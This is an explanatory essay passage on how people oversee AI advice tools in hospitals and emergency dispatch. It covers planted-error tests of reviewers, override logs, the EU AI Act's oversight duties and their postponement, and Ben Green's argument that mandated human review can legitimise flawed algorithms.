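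Managers can plant errors in an AI tool's advice to test the people who review it, rather than the tool itself. A nurse who reads 20 pieces of advice per shift from a tool that is wrong once in 200 cases will see one error every ten shifts on average, so her manager would need 300 shifts to see how she handles 30 errors. If the software adds one fake error for every 50 pieces of advice, 75 shifts are enough. If she catches 15 of the 30 fakes, her true catch rate is probably between a third and two thirds. The system has to reveal each fake before anyone acts on it, and if the fakes are easier to spot than real errors, the test will overstate how often she catches real ones.

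Airports already test their screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. This may also keep them alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In a later study, Wolfe's team reduced such misses with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people got immediate feedback. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with nurses or dispatchers who check AI advice.

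An override log should record the advice, the person's decision, the reason and the outcome, because the override rate alone is not very informative. The Kenyan review of red alerts is a good model because the experts judged both the advice and the response. A small dispatch centre could do the same with 50 cases a month, which would take a few hours of a senior person's time.

Incident reporting works only if people are willing to report. Since the 1970s, US pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. By contrast, the AI ban that West Midlands Police introduced after the invented football match discourages such reports.

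Someone also needs the authority to stop the tool's use. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Few organisations have an equivalent for everyday use, and the manager who bought the software often decides whether it is failing. That manager will find it harder to dismiss stopping conditions agreed in advance than a colleague's unease.

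### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) turns several of these recommendations into law for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

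Under other articles, the hospital or dispatch centre that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. Developers must report serious incidents to the authorities, within ten days if someone has died. The Act comes closest to requiring an independent check in its rule for systems that identify people at a distance by face or other physical features. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions for police.

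The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triages emergency patients. A cardiac arrest alert like the one in Copenhagen clearly fits, as would Seattle's nurse-line prompts if a European city used them. A voice assistant that answers only a non-emergency number is harder to classify, because it is debatable whether its callers are making emergency calls.

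Transcription tools may be exempt from the rules, because the Act excludes systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk of harm. The developer makes the first assessment of whether a system qualifies. Yet a transcript can determine how a call is handled just as a risk score can, as the dropped "not" in the opening example showed. A centre that repurposes a general chatbot for triage may also take on the legal duties of a developer.

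None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most systems on the list, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, which includes much medical software, the new date is 2 August 2028. Under the original Act, systems already in use when the duties begin are covered only once their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay gives regulators time to finish the technical standards and gives hospitals and dispatch centres more than a year to install tools before the rules apply.

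Elsewhere the law often requires less. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the assistant in the clinic trial fell outside its remit, so external scrutiny came mainly from ethics committees and the trial's safety board. Bengio and colleagues observe that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices.

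### Green's objection to required oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies that prescribe it and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools without correcting them. Officials can defend a questionable system by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person takes the blame when the system fails.

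Suppose an agency's staff make the wrong decision in 3% of cases. The agency would rightly reject a tool that is wrong in 5% if the tool worked alone, but it approves the tool because the vendor says an officer will review every result. If officers catch only a fifth of the errors, 4% of decisions will still be wrong, which is worse than having no tool.

Article 14 obliges developers to make oversight possible and to help people stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't specify what share of errors the overseers must catch. A developer could probably meet much of this requirement with a training course and an on-screen warning, although training didn't fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from errors in the advice.

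The best reply is that, besides human oversight, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and developers to manage risks and monitor performance after release, so a flawed tool should fail on those grounds whoever reviews it. Imperfect reviewers also catch errors. In the study of heart recordings, clinicians rejected about three quarters of the false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, and removing the clinicians would have exposed all the misdiagnosed patients to unnecessary treatment. This reply is convincing where regulators enforce the other requirements, but much weaker where human review is the only safeguard, as it was in most of Seattle's programme.

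Required oversight can also fail by letting people overrule a tool that is better than they are. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* compared clinicians alone, clinicians with AI and GPT-5 alone on kidney cases. The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 37% of answers from clinicians alone, 58% from clinicians with AI and 77% from GPT-5 alone. According to epocrates's summary of a 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues think AI alone will probably soon do better at some mental tasks than AI controlled by doctors, while regulation still assumes a supervising human. Written cases are a poor guide to how often a tool will fail badly on a ward. Somebody still has to be able to stop it, but there are ways to keep that control other than a right to override every answer.

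Green would let governments keep human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would be able to review both before the tool goes live. The planted-error test would supply much of the evidence about oversight. In the example above, it would have shown that officers catch one error in five, and the agency could have worked out the 4% before it signed the contract.
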